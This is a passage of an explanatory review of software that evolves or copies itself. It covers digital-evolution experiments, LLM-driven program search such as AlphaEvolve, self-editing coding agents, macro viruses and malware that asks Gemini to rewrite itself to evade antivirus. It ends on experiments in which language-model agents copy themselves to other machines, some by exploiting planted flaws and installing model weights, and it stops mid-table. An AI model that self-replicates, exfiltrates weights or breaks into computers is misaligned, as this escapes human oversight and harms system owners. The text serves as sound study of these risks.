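Even so, Cicala and colleagues think the 32-byte length limits what can evolve. They also note that polynomials are simple and all of one kind, and that the Z80's instructions had fixed meanings from the start, unlike the ingredients of early life. They did not systematically study whether programs mix their code, but most of the successful replicators they inspected copied themselves without any mixing. The programs also had no way to work on a task together.

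Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) took up that last point in *Tapes Together Strong*. In their soup of 16,384 random Z80 programs, every instruction uses one unit of energy, and each program receives 24 units per round. When two programs meet, both run at once, and the one with more energy is more likely to execute the next instruction. The team also added an instruction that takes energy from the other program, a fifth of which is lost in the transfer.

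Self-replicators again arose from random bytes, and stealing stayed rare even when the simulator paired programs at random. Jha and colleagues call programs that do not steal cooperative, though they acknowledge that these programs still reproduce by overwriting their partners. When the team made stealing a one-byte instruction, which is easier to evolve, the average share of stealing programs ranged from 7.5% to 31%, depending on how much a theft took.

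In a further experiment, programs had to earn most of their energy by adding numbers. A program could add a constant to its own input, or it could add its partner's input to its own, which takes more instructions. The rewards, in multiples of the usual 24 units, formed a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Partner does the joint sum | Partner does the solo sum |
|---|---|---|
| **Program does the joint sum** | 6 each | 2 for the program, 7 for the partner |
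| **Program does the solo sum** | 7 for the program, 2 for the partner | 5 each |

A program earns more from the solo sum whatever its partner does, yet programs came to favour the joint sum, especially when they met only their neighbours on a grid. Replicators surround themselves with their own copies, so a program that does the joint sum often meets another that does the same, and both earn 6 instead of 5. However, the programs never had to divide up a problem too large for one of them, because each could read both inputs and do the whole addition alone.

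### The five questions for the Z80 programs

Cicala and colleagues' two versions give different answers to most of the questions:

| | Evolved copying | Built-in copying |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the first replicator? | Nobody; it arose from random bytes | There is none, because programs do not copy themselves |
| Who does the copying? | The program, usually with the chip's block-copy instruction | The simulator |
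| Where does variation come from? | Random starting bytes, mutation, and programs rewriting themselves and each other | Random starting bytes and mutation |
| What selects? | Success in overwriting others, with more chances for programs that pass the researchers' test | The researchers' test |
| Who supplies the machine and its rules? | Zilog designed the instruction set; the researchers built the grid, the tasks and the rules for meetings | The same |

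## Software written and selected by other software

The Z80 programs solved more problems when the simulator copied them than when they had to copy themselves. Most attempts to evolve useful software also leave the copying to an outer program. No person writes the resulting code line by line, but the code does not copy itself. For decades this method produced only very small programs. It became much more useful when language models trained on enormous amounts of text and code replaced random mutation as the source of changes.

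### Genetic programming and Yampolskiy's objection

In genetic programming, which Koza established in the 1990s, an evolutionary algorithm scores programs by running them on examples of a problem. The algorithm often makes new programs by swapping pieces between two of the best. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* lists controlling finless rockets and patching software bugs among the tasks where evolutionary algorithms rival human designers.

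In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) reviewed the field's most impressive results and concluded that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He counted software as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. "From scratch" meant that the search did not begin with an existing version of the software, although the new program could call existing libraries. Automatic bug patching does not meet this condition because it starts from an existing program.

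One of Yampolskiy's examples is AI Programmer, a system that took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" and 6,057,200 to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". The second text is about eight times as long but took about a thousand times as many generations. Koza's group got two patentable inventions from a 28.8-day run on a 1,000-node machine, but Yampolskiy regarded such results as optimization rather than programming.

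He gave two main explanations. The first was that working programs are scattered through a vast space with few gradual paths between them, so selection can rarely reach one through small improvements. The second was that computers are too slow. He cited an estimate that repeating the evolution of nervous systems within a year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer managed about 10^17. Scoring was also difficult because nobody knows how to write a formula that rates an operating system without asking people to use it.

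The computing estimate is weak evidence, because evolving brains is a far larger task than evolving software that a programmer could write in an hour. The point about gradual paths is stronger. In Avida, EQU evolved only when simpler functions also earned rewards. Even so, the 32-byte Z80 program for n⁶ + n² + n arguably meets Yampolskiy's conditions, since many programmers would need more than an hour to match it, though it is far simpler than the software that companies pay programmers to write.

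### Core War with a language model making the changes

Core War, a game from 1984, shows how much difference a language model makes, because researchers had already tried genetic programming on it. Programs called warriors start at random places in a ring of memory, usually 8,000 cells long, and take turns executing one instruction. A process dies if it executes an instruction called DAT, and the last warrior running wins. Some warriors scatter DATs through memory, where an opponent may execute them. Others scan for the opponent first, and others copy themselves to many places so that some copy survives. The warriors evolved in earlier work mostly did well only in small memories.

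Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to write and modify warriors. Larger models brought no significant improvement in early trials. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The outer program picks a warrior at random from an archive.
2. It gives the model the warrior's code and a short manual for the game's language, and asks for a change that could improve performance.
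3. It runs the new warrior in battles, then records its score, how many processes it started and how much memory it used.
4. It compares the new warrior only with the archived one that behaves most like it, and keeps the better of the two.

The archive, which uses a technique called MAP-Elites, is a grid with the number of processes along one side and the amount of memory along the other. Each square holds the best warrior found so far with that combination. A mediocre warrior with an unusual approach therefore survives, and a later change may turn it into a good one. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single square, the results got significantly worse.

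The score rewards a warrior for surviving and for eliminating its opponents. In a battle between N warriors, the simulator awards N points evenly over time and divides them among the warriors still alive. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, it gets half a point and the winner gets one and a half.

In the first experiment, the team evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones, with 1,000 rounds of modification for each. Against 283 of the 294, at least one evolved warrior won or tied. Warriors that the model wrote in a single attempt beat 1.7% of the human-written ones on average. When the model made eight attempts at each opponent, the best attempts together beat 22.1%. So selection greatly improved on what the model could do unaided. But the evolved warriors were specialists, and each beat or tied with only 27.9% of the human-written warriors on average. The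 figure of 283 therefore mostly measures how often the method can beat or tie with an opponent it has trained against.

In each round of the full method, the outer program evolves a new warrior against all the earlier winners, and the new warrior then joins them as an opponent for the next round. The method is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species must keep evolving just to hold their place. Kumar and colleagues ran the method from 96 different starting warriors and tested the winners against 317 human-written ones. On average, winners from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of the human-written warriors. One of the better winners beat 80% of them and tied with another 4%.

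When warriors faced up to ten earlier winners instead of only the latest, they also produced 77% fewer circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Winners from separate runs increasingly did well against the same opponents, but their code did not become more alike. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The tendency is weak and appears only in statistics across many runs. All the runs used the same language model, so its biases may explain part of the convergence, although they would probably have made the code converge too.

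Some of these warriors copy themselves during a battle, but only to survive it. The outer program selects which warriors have descendants, and the language model writes those descendants.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind had used the same basic arrangement for mathematics in 2023, in its FunSearch system. It was unreliable. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) notes that only 4 of 140 runs found its best-known result, which concerned large sets of points with no three in a line. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which can evolve entire codebases instead of single functions.

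A user gives AlphaEvolve instructions, an initial program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. The system prompts Google's Gemini models with earlier programs, and the models propose changes. AlphaEvolve then runs and scores the results and stores the good ones for later prompts. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it keeps the stored programs varied with MAP-Elites or with separate subpopulations, called islands.

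AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Google also put several of its programs to work:

- A rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.
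- A rewritten arithmetic circuit, with unnecessary bits removed, went into the design of a forthcoming TPU, Google's chip for AI, after passing checks that it still gave correct results.
- A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made one part of Gemini's training code 23% faster and cut the model's total training time by 1%.

The last two changes affect systems that AlphaEvolve depends on. The gain in training time is small because the improved code accounts for only about 5% of the total, so even making it infinitely fast would have saved only about that much. Such savings compound only if the system keeps finding new ones.

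By May 2026, Google's engineers were regularly using AlphaEvolve to design the next generation of TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). One circuit that AlphaEvolve designed, which chief scientist Jeff Dean called counterintuitive, went directly into the silicon. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months.

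People still do much of the work of deciding what the system should look for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months refining their goals and discovering constraints they had left out. An evaluator scores results only by the criteria its author wrote, so a missing criterion can lead the search to a useless answer.

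The software around the model can be much simpler than AlphaEvolve's. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that broke ten records for packing circles, at a cost of $28. The script keeps only the current best program instead of an archive of alternatives, uses a model to propose a change, and tests the result. Variety helped in Core War, but some problems can evidently be solved without it, given a good model and a reliable score.

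### Agents that edit their own code

AlphaEvolve changes a program that its user supplies, while the Darwin Gödel Machine changes its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for real AI systems, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the changes instead.

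What evolves is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary code that lets the model read files, run commands and edit programs. Only the scaffold changes. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. Each cycle works as follows:

1. The outer program picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
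2. A fixed procedure has a model study the parent's test results and propose a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The outer program tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well. It archives any agent that works and can still edit code.

A change that destroys an agent's ability to edit code ends the agent's lineage, as do most mutations to the builder or copier of von Neumann's automaton.

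After 80 cycles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the best agent fixed 50.0% of the real open-source software bugs it was tested on from the SWE-bench benchmark, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench scores are based on at most 200 tasks, so the sampling error is roughly three or four percentage points, and chance cannot explain a 30-point gain.

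The changes were practical, and a programmer might have made them. Later agents viewed files by line and replaced pieces of text, whereas the first agent had handled entire files. They also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best. These improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original.

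Zhang and colleagues also tested the two main parts of the design. When the first agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only the latest working agent, one bad change made later improvement harder. With the full archive, the search could go through worse agents to reach better ones. The best agent's ancestry included two steps where the score fell, much as the successful lineage in Avida passed through harmful mutations before it evolved EQU.

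The agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Each SWE-bench run took about two weeks and used a lot of paid model time. A similar system without such an archive, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, improved from 17% to 53% on a different sample of SWE-bench tasks, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026).

### The strongest successors in 2026

Later systems have changed how the outer program selects agents, what evidence it gives them, and which parts they can edit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well all their descendants perform, because an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do.

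Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built on that system in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. Earlier agents revised their code after studying one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel version can also show an agent several of its own attempts, or an attempt at the same task by an agent from another line. The second option resembles breeding between lines, but the failing agent studies what the other did and writes its own version rather than splicing in the other's code. On the 60-task selection from Polyglot, the score rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, but only to 74.6% without comparisons between lines.

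In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the evaluators evolve too. For coding, they evolved a reviewer that judges the coding agent's work alongside the benchmark's ordinary tests. The reviewer stays fixed for a period while rival reviewers evolve. A rival then replaces it only if the rival does better on work that people or objective tests have already judged. After a replacement, the outer program discards the scores that depended on the old reviewer, since they aren't comparable with the new reviewer's scores.

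This arrangement can also correct some of an evaluator's weaknesses. In an experiment with scientific papers, the system collected machine-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted, then rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that was equally strict with human-written and machine-written papers.

The table gives the main coding results. The starting score for the Red Queen system is the plain model's score (GPT-6 Astra) in a standard scaffold.

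| System | Language model | Benchmark | Start | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Huxley | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Huxley | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |
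| Red Queen | GPT-6 Astra, low effort | DeepSWE, unseen tasks | 68.8% | 82.1% |

Some of the gaps are less impressive than they look. On SWE-bench, the Mendel system's lead over the Huxley system is three tasks out of 60, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few repeat runs. The lead on Polyglot is much larger and is better evidence that the method works. The evolved Polyglot scaffold also scored 96.9% on the full benchmark of 225 tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

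The underlying model matters at least as much as the scaffold. The Qwen agent started at 68.3% on SWE-bench, well above the 50.0% that the Darwin system reached after two weeks, although the sets of tasks differ. With GPT-6 Astra, the Red Queen scaffold raised the score by 13.3 percentage points at low reasoning effort, but by only 2.7, from 83.0% to 85.7%, at high effort. A good scaffold partly makes up for a model's lack of reasoning. The scaffold from a search with a fixed evaluator scored 75.0% at low effort and 82.1% at high effort, where the plain model scored 83.0%.

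In the Darwin system, people had written the procedure that proposes improvements, and it was specific to coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts this procedure into the code that agents can edit. On Polyglot, it improved about as much as the Darwin system. In a test of predicting which scientific papers conferences had accepted, its median score rose from 0 to 0.71. The starting score is misleading because the first agent failed to put its answers in the required format. A version of the Darwin system that people had adapted to the task scored 0.59, and the difference between the two systems was not statistically significant.

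More importantly, Zhang and colleagues found that improvement procedures evolved on paper review and robotics could also improve agents at grading mathematical proofs. These procedures had acquired features such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance. They produced substantial gains, whereas the original procedure typically produced none in 50 attempts.

So these systems can become better at making improvements, at least on a set of benchmarks. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, this is not yet the self-accelerating improvement that Schmidhuber's idea suggests. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested the next step by having an evolved research agent take over the job of improving other research agents. The agent kept finding improvements, but the results were too noisy, and further runs too expensive, to establish whether it did the job better than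 a strong starting agent.

### AI-written code at Anthropic

Outside these experiments, language models now write much of the software at the companies that develop them. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure was in the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

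The percentage counts lines of code that go into production. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are included. Both figures measure only who wrote the code. Engineers set the goals, direct the work and review the results, and the company says Claude remains much weaker than people at choosing goals. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

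In most of this work, a model writes a change, tests and reviewers accept or reject it, and there is no population of competing programs. Claude now also reviews proposed changes, partly because human review has become a bottleneck.

One of Anthropic's regular tests comes closer to AlphaEvolve. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code faster without changing the results, by repeatedly rewriting, running and timing it. The model runs this search itself, though people choose the task and the checks in advance. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

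### What people and outer programs supply

The five questions show how far these systems are from self-replication:

| | Digital Red Queen | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the first program? | A person or a language model | Usually the user | The researchers |
| Who does the copying? | The outer program | The outer program | The outer program, which keeps the archive and starts each new agent from its parent's code |
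| Where does variation come from? | A language model's edits | Language models' edits | The agent's edits to its own code |
| What selects? | Battles, under the researchers' scoring rule | The user's evaluator | Coding benchmarks and the ability to edit code |
| Who supplies the machine and its rules? | The game's designers and the researchers | Google | The researchers, with Anthropic's model |

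The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to a self-replicator because the agent's own code helps produce its successor. But that code would do nothing without the language model, which the agent neither contains nor copies.

By Yampolskiy's measure, these systems now write non-trivial software. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini, for example, replaced weeks of expert effort. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin system start with working programs rather than from scratch, but the first Core War experiment did not start with human-written warriors. All of these systems depend on people, who wrote the scoring rules and the code the models learned from.

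That training also lets them get around the obstacle Yampolskiy described. A random change to a program usually breaks it, while a language model proposes changes that resemble ones programmers have made before. Kumar and colleagues note that such prior knowledge can speed up a search by orders of magnitude. The recent successes therefore do not refute Yampolskiy's claim about random mutation, and they give no reason to expect that a population of programs could do the same without a language model.

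His problem with scoring has been harder to avoid. Iacob and colleagues' evolved evaluators can score work that no automatic test covers, but the outer program still selects among these evaluators using human decisions, such as grades for proofs and verdicts on papers.

Systems differ in how they divide the work between the model and the outer program. In AlphaEvolve, the model only proposes programs, and the search follows a procedure that people designed. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes a system in which an agent writes its own tools and runs experiments before submitting a candidate, and a second agent can turn past sessions into skills for later ones.

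## Computer viruses and worms outside the laboratory

Computer viruses and worms are nearly the opposite of the coding agents just described, because they copy themselves but people write almost all of their improvements. A virus puts its code into another program or document and runs when somebody uses that host. A worm is a complete program that travels between machines over a network. Both run on real computers without their owners' consent.

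The best-known early case is the Internet Worm of November 1988, which replicated out of control on thousands of machines and clogged both the machines and the network (Spafford, 1994, *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*). Viruses on personal computers spread through infected disks and shared software. Brain, which appeared in January 1986, was the first significant virus for MS-DOS, then the usual operating system on PCs. Seven years later there were several thousand viruses, and the number of infected systems was roughly doubling every year.

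Computer viruses and worms replicate in large numbers, and antivirus software removes some more effectively than others. Whether they evolve depends on whether they also vary in ways that their copies inherit and that affect how well they spread.

### Variation that the author built in

Early antivirus scanners recognized a virus by a fixed sequence of bytes. Virus writers responded with polymorphic viruses, which change their bytes but not their behavior each time they copy themselves, for example by encrypting their code with a new random key.

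This is variation without much evolution. Spafford points out that a programmer wrote the routine that makes the changes, so a human determined their pattern. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011), in *Darwin Inside the Machines*, call it cryptic variation and note that a detector that recognizes the program's behaviour catches every variant equally. A copy that happens to get a key that hides it from a scanner also can't pass on that advantage, because its offspring get new random keys.

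Malware (harmful software of all kinds) has changed greatly over the years, mostly because people rewrote it. Attackers created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007, and as far as Iliopoulos and colleagues knew, people had designed all of them. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) compares 25 years of such changes to the way one community of plants and animals replaces another. Changes in computers and antivirus software favoured some types of malware over others, but programmers wrote the new types.

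### Variation that nobody intended

Accidental changes usually destroy a virus written in machine code, because nearly every byte matters. In *Mushy Mutating Macros*, Chess compares such code to an eggshell, which breaks if its shape changes much. But the Frodo virus kept spreading even though a bug sometimes corrupted part of its code, because that part rarely ran. Iliopoulos and colleagues also describe a corrupted version of the CIH virus that could still replicate and that most scanners missed.

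Macro viruses, which became common in the 1990s, are more like clay in Chess's comparison. A macro is a small program stored in a document. Microsoft Word can run it when somebody opens or saves the file. Macro viruses copied their macros from document to document. They often contained comments, spare copies of the spreading code, and instructions to ignore errors, so many could survive damage. In *Macro Virus Identification Problems*, Bontchev suspects the redundancy came from laziness rather than foresight.

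Chess and Bontchev recorded several kinds of accidental change:

| Virus | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NPAD | Random corruption | Virtually all of its more than 70 variants arose this way |
| Rapi | A bug left some macros behind during copying | Two successive reduced versions, the second of them stable |
| Dzt | One of its two macros disappeared | The remaining macro could spread alone |
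| Showoff | It picked up a macro belonging to Rapi | Variants that combined parts of two viruses |
| Cebu | It copied every macro it found in a document | Copies that carried users' macros and those of an antivirus tool |

Antivirus programs created new viruses too. A computer could be infected with the Concept virus and then with Dzt, which replaced one of Concept's macros with its own macro of the same name. An antivirus program that could detect only Concept would delete Concept's macros by name, including the replacement, but leave Dzt's other macro, which was enough to form a new virus. Bontchev found that many of the scanners on sale had this flaw.

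Virus researchers called the mixing of two viruses mating. Muttik (1999), in *Throwback Thursday*, lists what can happen when two of the later macro viruses infect the same document. Both may stop working, both may spread side by side, or they may form a mixture, which can later lose pieces or stop replicating. Spafford had mentioned an earlier case on the Macintosh, where two strains of a virus combined but their offspring usually could not replicate.

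Viruses have also infected worms. Iliopoulos and colleagues report that the virus Pinfi attached itself to worms and spread with them to new environments. Security products did not always recognize the infected worm, so the combination helped both survive.

Iliopoulos and colleagues say that a single error in Word produced thousands of accidental variants, but these may include very few new behaviours. Bontchev counts any different set of macros as a different virus, so one corrupted macro can add several viruses to the list. Rapi, for example, existed in three stages, and corruption of a macro that all three contained could add three viruses.

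### Whether any variant spread better than its parent

Nobody seems to have measured how far the accidental variants spread. The corrupted CIH virus plausibly had an advantage because most scanners missed it, but its spread can't be inferred from that alone.

Chess describes a hypothetical macro virus that displays a silly message every March, so many users notice it and remove it. On one computer, a harmless macro with the same name happens to replace the one that displays the message. The new version spreads without the message, so fewer users notice it, and it should become more common than the original. This would be natural selection. Each step resembles something that macro viruses really did, but Chess does not claim that the whole sequence ever happened.

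The Word macro virus CAP may have benefited from its variability. It could consist of many different sets of macros, depending on the user's version of Word and on what other macros were present. Most antivirus programs could not handle it properly for months, which Bontchev gives as one reason for its worldwide success. But CAP's author had built in some of that variability, and the variability helped CAP as a whole rather than giving one variant an advantage over another.

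Word 97 provided a larger test. It could not run macros written in the old language, so it automatically translated them, including viruses, into a new one. About a thousand viruses were candidates for translation. Bontchev's *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion* reports that a year and a half after the release, a widely used list of viruses in circulation reliably included only five translated ones. Word 97 would not translate some well-known viruses, translated encrypted ones into a form that could not replicate, and had not yet reached many large organizations.

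Wazzu was one translated virus that did succeed. According to *The Macro Virus infestation*, it came from a document that somebody opened in Word 97, probably in a test version whose virus filter did not work, and then spread all over the world. The new virus could run in Word 97 and its parent could not, so it certainly did better there. Nobody had planned it, but the change came from Microsoft's translation software, not from a copying error.

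Macro viruses probably came closer than any other malware to evolving by accident. They copied themselves, their copies inherited many of the accidental changes, and antivirus software removed some versions sooner than others. Most of the recorded changes damaged or removed macros, or added ones that people had written for other purposes. Nothing in these records resembles the chain of parasites and defences that evolved in Tierra. The old macro language was widely used for only a few years, so the records don't rule out that more could have evolved. Chess expected people to keep writing the most important new viruses.

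### The argument over whether malware could evolve

Thomas Ray, who created Tierra, thought that viruses and worms were capable of self-replication "but fortunately, not evolution", mainly because ordinary machine code is brittle. More than twenty years later, LaBar and colleagues still cited computer viruses as an example of replicators that cannot evolve. They then tested how common the ability to evolve was among random replicators in Avida.

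Spafford reached a similar conclusion by comparing viruses with a list of the properties of life. Viruses store a description of themselves and interact with their surroundings, but the computer does the copying and uses the energy. He compared a virus to the blueprints for a photocopier, which do nothing until somebody follows them. He was firmer about evolution, arguing that programmers were the only source of change and that a virus able to evolve would probably have to be larger than the operating system it ran on.

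Macro viruses, which became widespread soon afterwards, showed that programmers were not the only source of change. The argument about size is also weak because it depends on the assumption that a program must contain the machinery for its own evolution. Tierra's ancestor, written in a language designed to tolerate mutation, contained none and still evolved.

Iliopoulos and colleagues put the case that malware could evolve. Adami was an author of both this paper and the later Avida study, but the two positions are compatible, since one concerns existing viruses and the other what somebody might build. The argument has four steps:

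1. Malware already replicates, and antivirus software already selects.
2. To evolve, it still needs inherited variation in what it does, and machine code is too brittle for random changes to supply this. Ideally, between 10% and 40% of mutations should have no effect on fitness.
3. Changes that add or exchange whole working pieces of code would be harmless much more often, as the macro viruses suggest.
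4. Viruses reproduce quickly. One population of bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate, and a computer virus could go through that many in weeks.

The third step is the most important. Code that works in one program may do nothing useful in another, and Iliopoulos and colleagues did not test experimentally how often it would be useful. Fast reproduction does not help either if the copies are exact, as they normally are on a computer.

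They also cite the evolution of EQU in Avida as evidence that complex functions can arise in days, but EQU never evolved when only the final result was rewarded. Antivirus software selects for viruses that escape detection, which may take only one lucky change, but not for partial progress toward a new way to break into a computer. Evolution therefore seems much more likely to help malware avoid a particular scanner than to give it complex new abilities.

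Iliopoulos and colleagues acknowledged that self-evolving malware had not appeared and that the few attempts to make it had failed. They added that evolution might produce mostly harmless forms, and that evolving viruses might share features defenders could detect.

Laboratory evidence is limited. *Taking the redpill* (2011) describes an attempt to evolve programs on ordinary PCs rather than in a simulated computer. The experiment had almost no natural selection, so it could not test whether pressure from antivirus software would produce new abilities. The Z80 replicators suggest that ordinary machine code is not always too brittle to evolve, but they only had to copy themselves into adjacent memory. A virus has to find a host and get its code to run there, even though the computer's makers are trying to prevent it.

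### Malware that asks a language model for code

A language model could supply what these viruses lacked, a way to change a program that usually leaves it working. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, malware that the group found in June 2025. It tries to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code so that antivirus software will not recognize it. One version requested a complete rewrite every hour. PROMPTFLUX also tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders.

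In principle, this comes closer to evolution than ordinary polymorphism, which only replaces one random key with another. If each rewritten version became the starting point for the next, changes could accumulate. But the model's task was to disguise the program, not to give it new abilities. PROMPTFLUX was also unfinished. Its author had switched off the self-updating function in one version, and Google found no ability to compromise a victim's computer. Google then disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. PROMPTFLUX relied on a company's servers to rewrite itself, unlike a virus that carries its own scrambling routine.

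Other malware uses language models without rewriting itself:

| Program | What the model does | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands for collecting documents and system information | Russian government-backed hackers used it against Ukraine |
| HONESTCUE | Writes the code for a second stage, which downloads other malware | Probably a proof of concept |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Four models vote on the next action from a fixed menu | Researchers never saw it run against a live target |

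Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE and found no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from such experiments. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), the copy of CLOSEDQUORUM that the security company Cisco Talos analysed contained only placeholders instead of the keys needed to use the models.

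Attacks became more automated during 2026. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in September, Google had not seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that by November, Google had identified a system that found and exploited weaknesses without human involvement, and had linked it to activity against French websites. But an automated attack is self-replication only if the attacking program leaves behind a copy that can do the same, as language models have done in experiments on breaking into other machines.

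### What viruses do for themselves

| | Polymorphic virus | Word macro virus | PROMPTFLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the first replicator? | A virus writer | A virus writer | An unidentified author |
| Who does the copying? | The virus, through the operating system | The virus, through Word's own copying commands | The program, through the operating system |
| Where does variation come from? | A routine its author wrote | Its author, corruption, lost or borrowed macros, and faulty removal | Gemini's rewrites, where that function is switched on |
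| What selects? | Antivirus software and users, though the disguises are not inherited | Antivirus software and users | Potentially antivirus software, but nobody has reported selection among its versions |
| Who supplies the machine and its rules? | Hardware and software companies, and the computer's owner | The same, with Microsoft's Word running the macros | The same, with Google's model doing the rewriting |

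## Language models that copy themselves to other machines

Copying a language model's file is easy, but getting into another computer and running the copy there is harder. In May 2026, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, published experiments in which models got into other computers and ran copies of themselves there. The new copies then attacked further machines (Min, 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*). Some of these replicas carried their own model, whereas PROMPTFLUX had relied on one on Google's servers.

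A working copy needs the model's weights, inference software that uses them to produce text, a scaffold, and a prompt with instructions. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers, set by training, that make up the model, and a model's size is usually given in billions of them. An agent that runs on an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, can copy all four parts, but an agent that runs on Claude or GPT can't copy the weights because they stay on the company's servers.

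### The first tests, in 2024 and 2025

Early experiments did not require the model to break into another machine. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. According to Živě.cz's *AI se umí zduplikovat!*, the team gave each model a Linux command line and the instruction "replicate yourself". The model had to work out which files it ran from, copy and adapt them, and start a second instance on the same computer or another one on the network. Llama succeeded in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%. In one failed trial, the model tried to fix an apparent fault by restarting the computer, which shut the model down.

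The models Pan and colleagues tested already had access to their own files, and copying files and starting a server are routine system administration. The experiment therefore supports a much narrower conclusion than their warning that self-copying models might eventually "form an AI species" and collude against people.

The result still mattered because evaluations of more capable models had found no such ability. The group's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), points out that those evaluations tested subtasks separately, whereas the group tested the job from start to finish. Živě.cz adds that the team gave the agent some extra help with its initial strategy. The results may therefore differ because of the scaffolds as much as the models.

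In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) greatly expanded the subtask approach with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks covered obtaining money, computing power and model weights, installing a copy, and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, or in nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks.

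Ten attempts make this a generous measure. If attempts are independent, a model reaches 50% when it succeeds only 6.7% of the time, since

1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.5

Replication also needs every stage to work. Four stages that each succeed half the time all succeed in only one run in 16.

The models tested in RepliBench could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread, and copy out weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass the identity checks that companies run on new customers and to set up copies that would keep running. UK AISI concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication, but that the ability could soon emerge. Those models are now well out of date, so RepliBench is most useful as a record of which steps were difficult in early 2025.

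### Palisade's experiments on breaking in

Palisade's agents had to find a flaw in a web application on another computer, use it to get in, and install a working model there with a copy of the scaffold and prompt. Palisade had planted four kinds of flaw. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, agents based on Qwen copied their own weights, while those based on Claude and GPT installed Qwen's weights.

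| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | itself | 6–19% |
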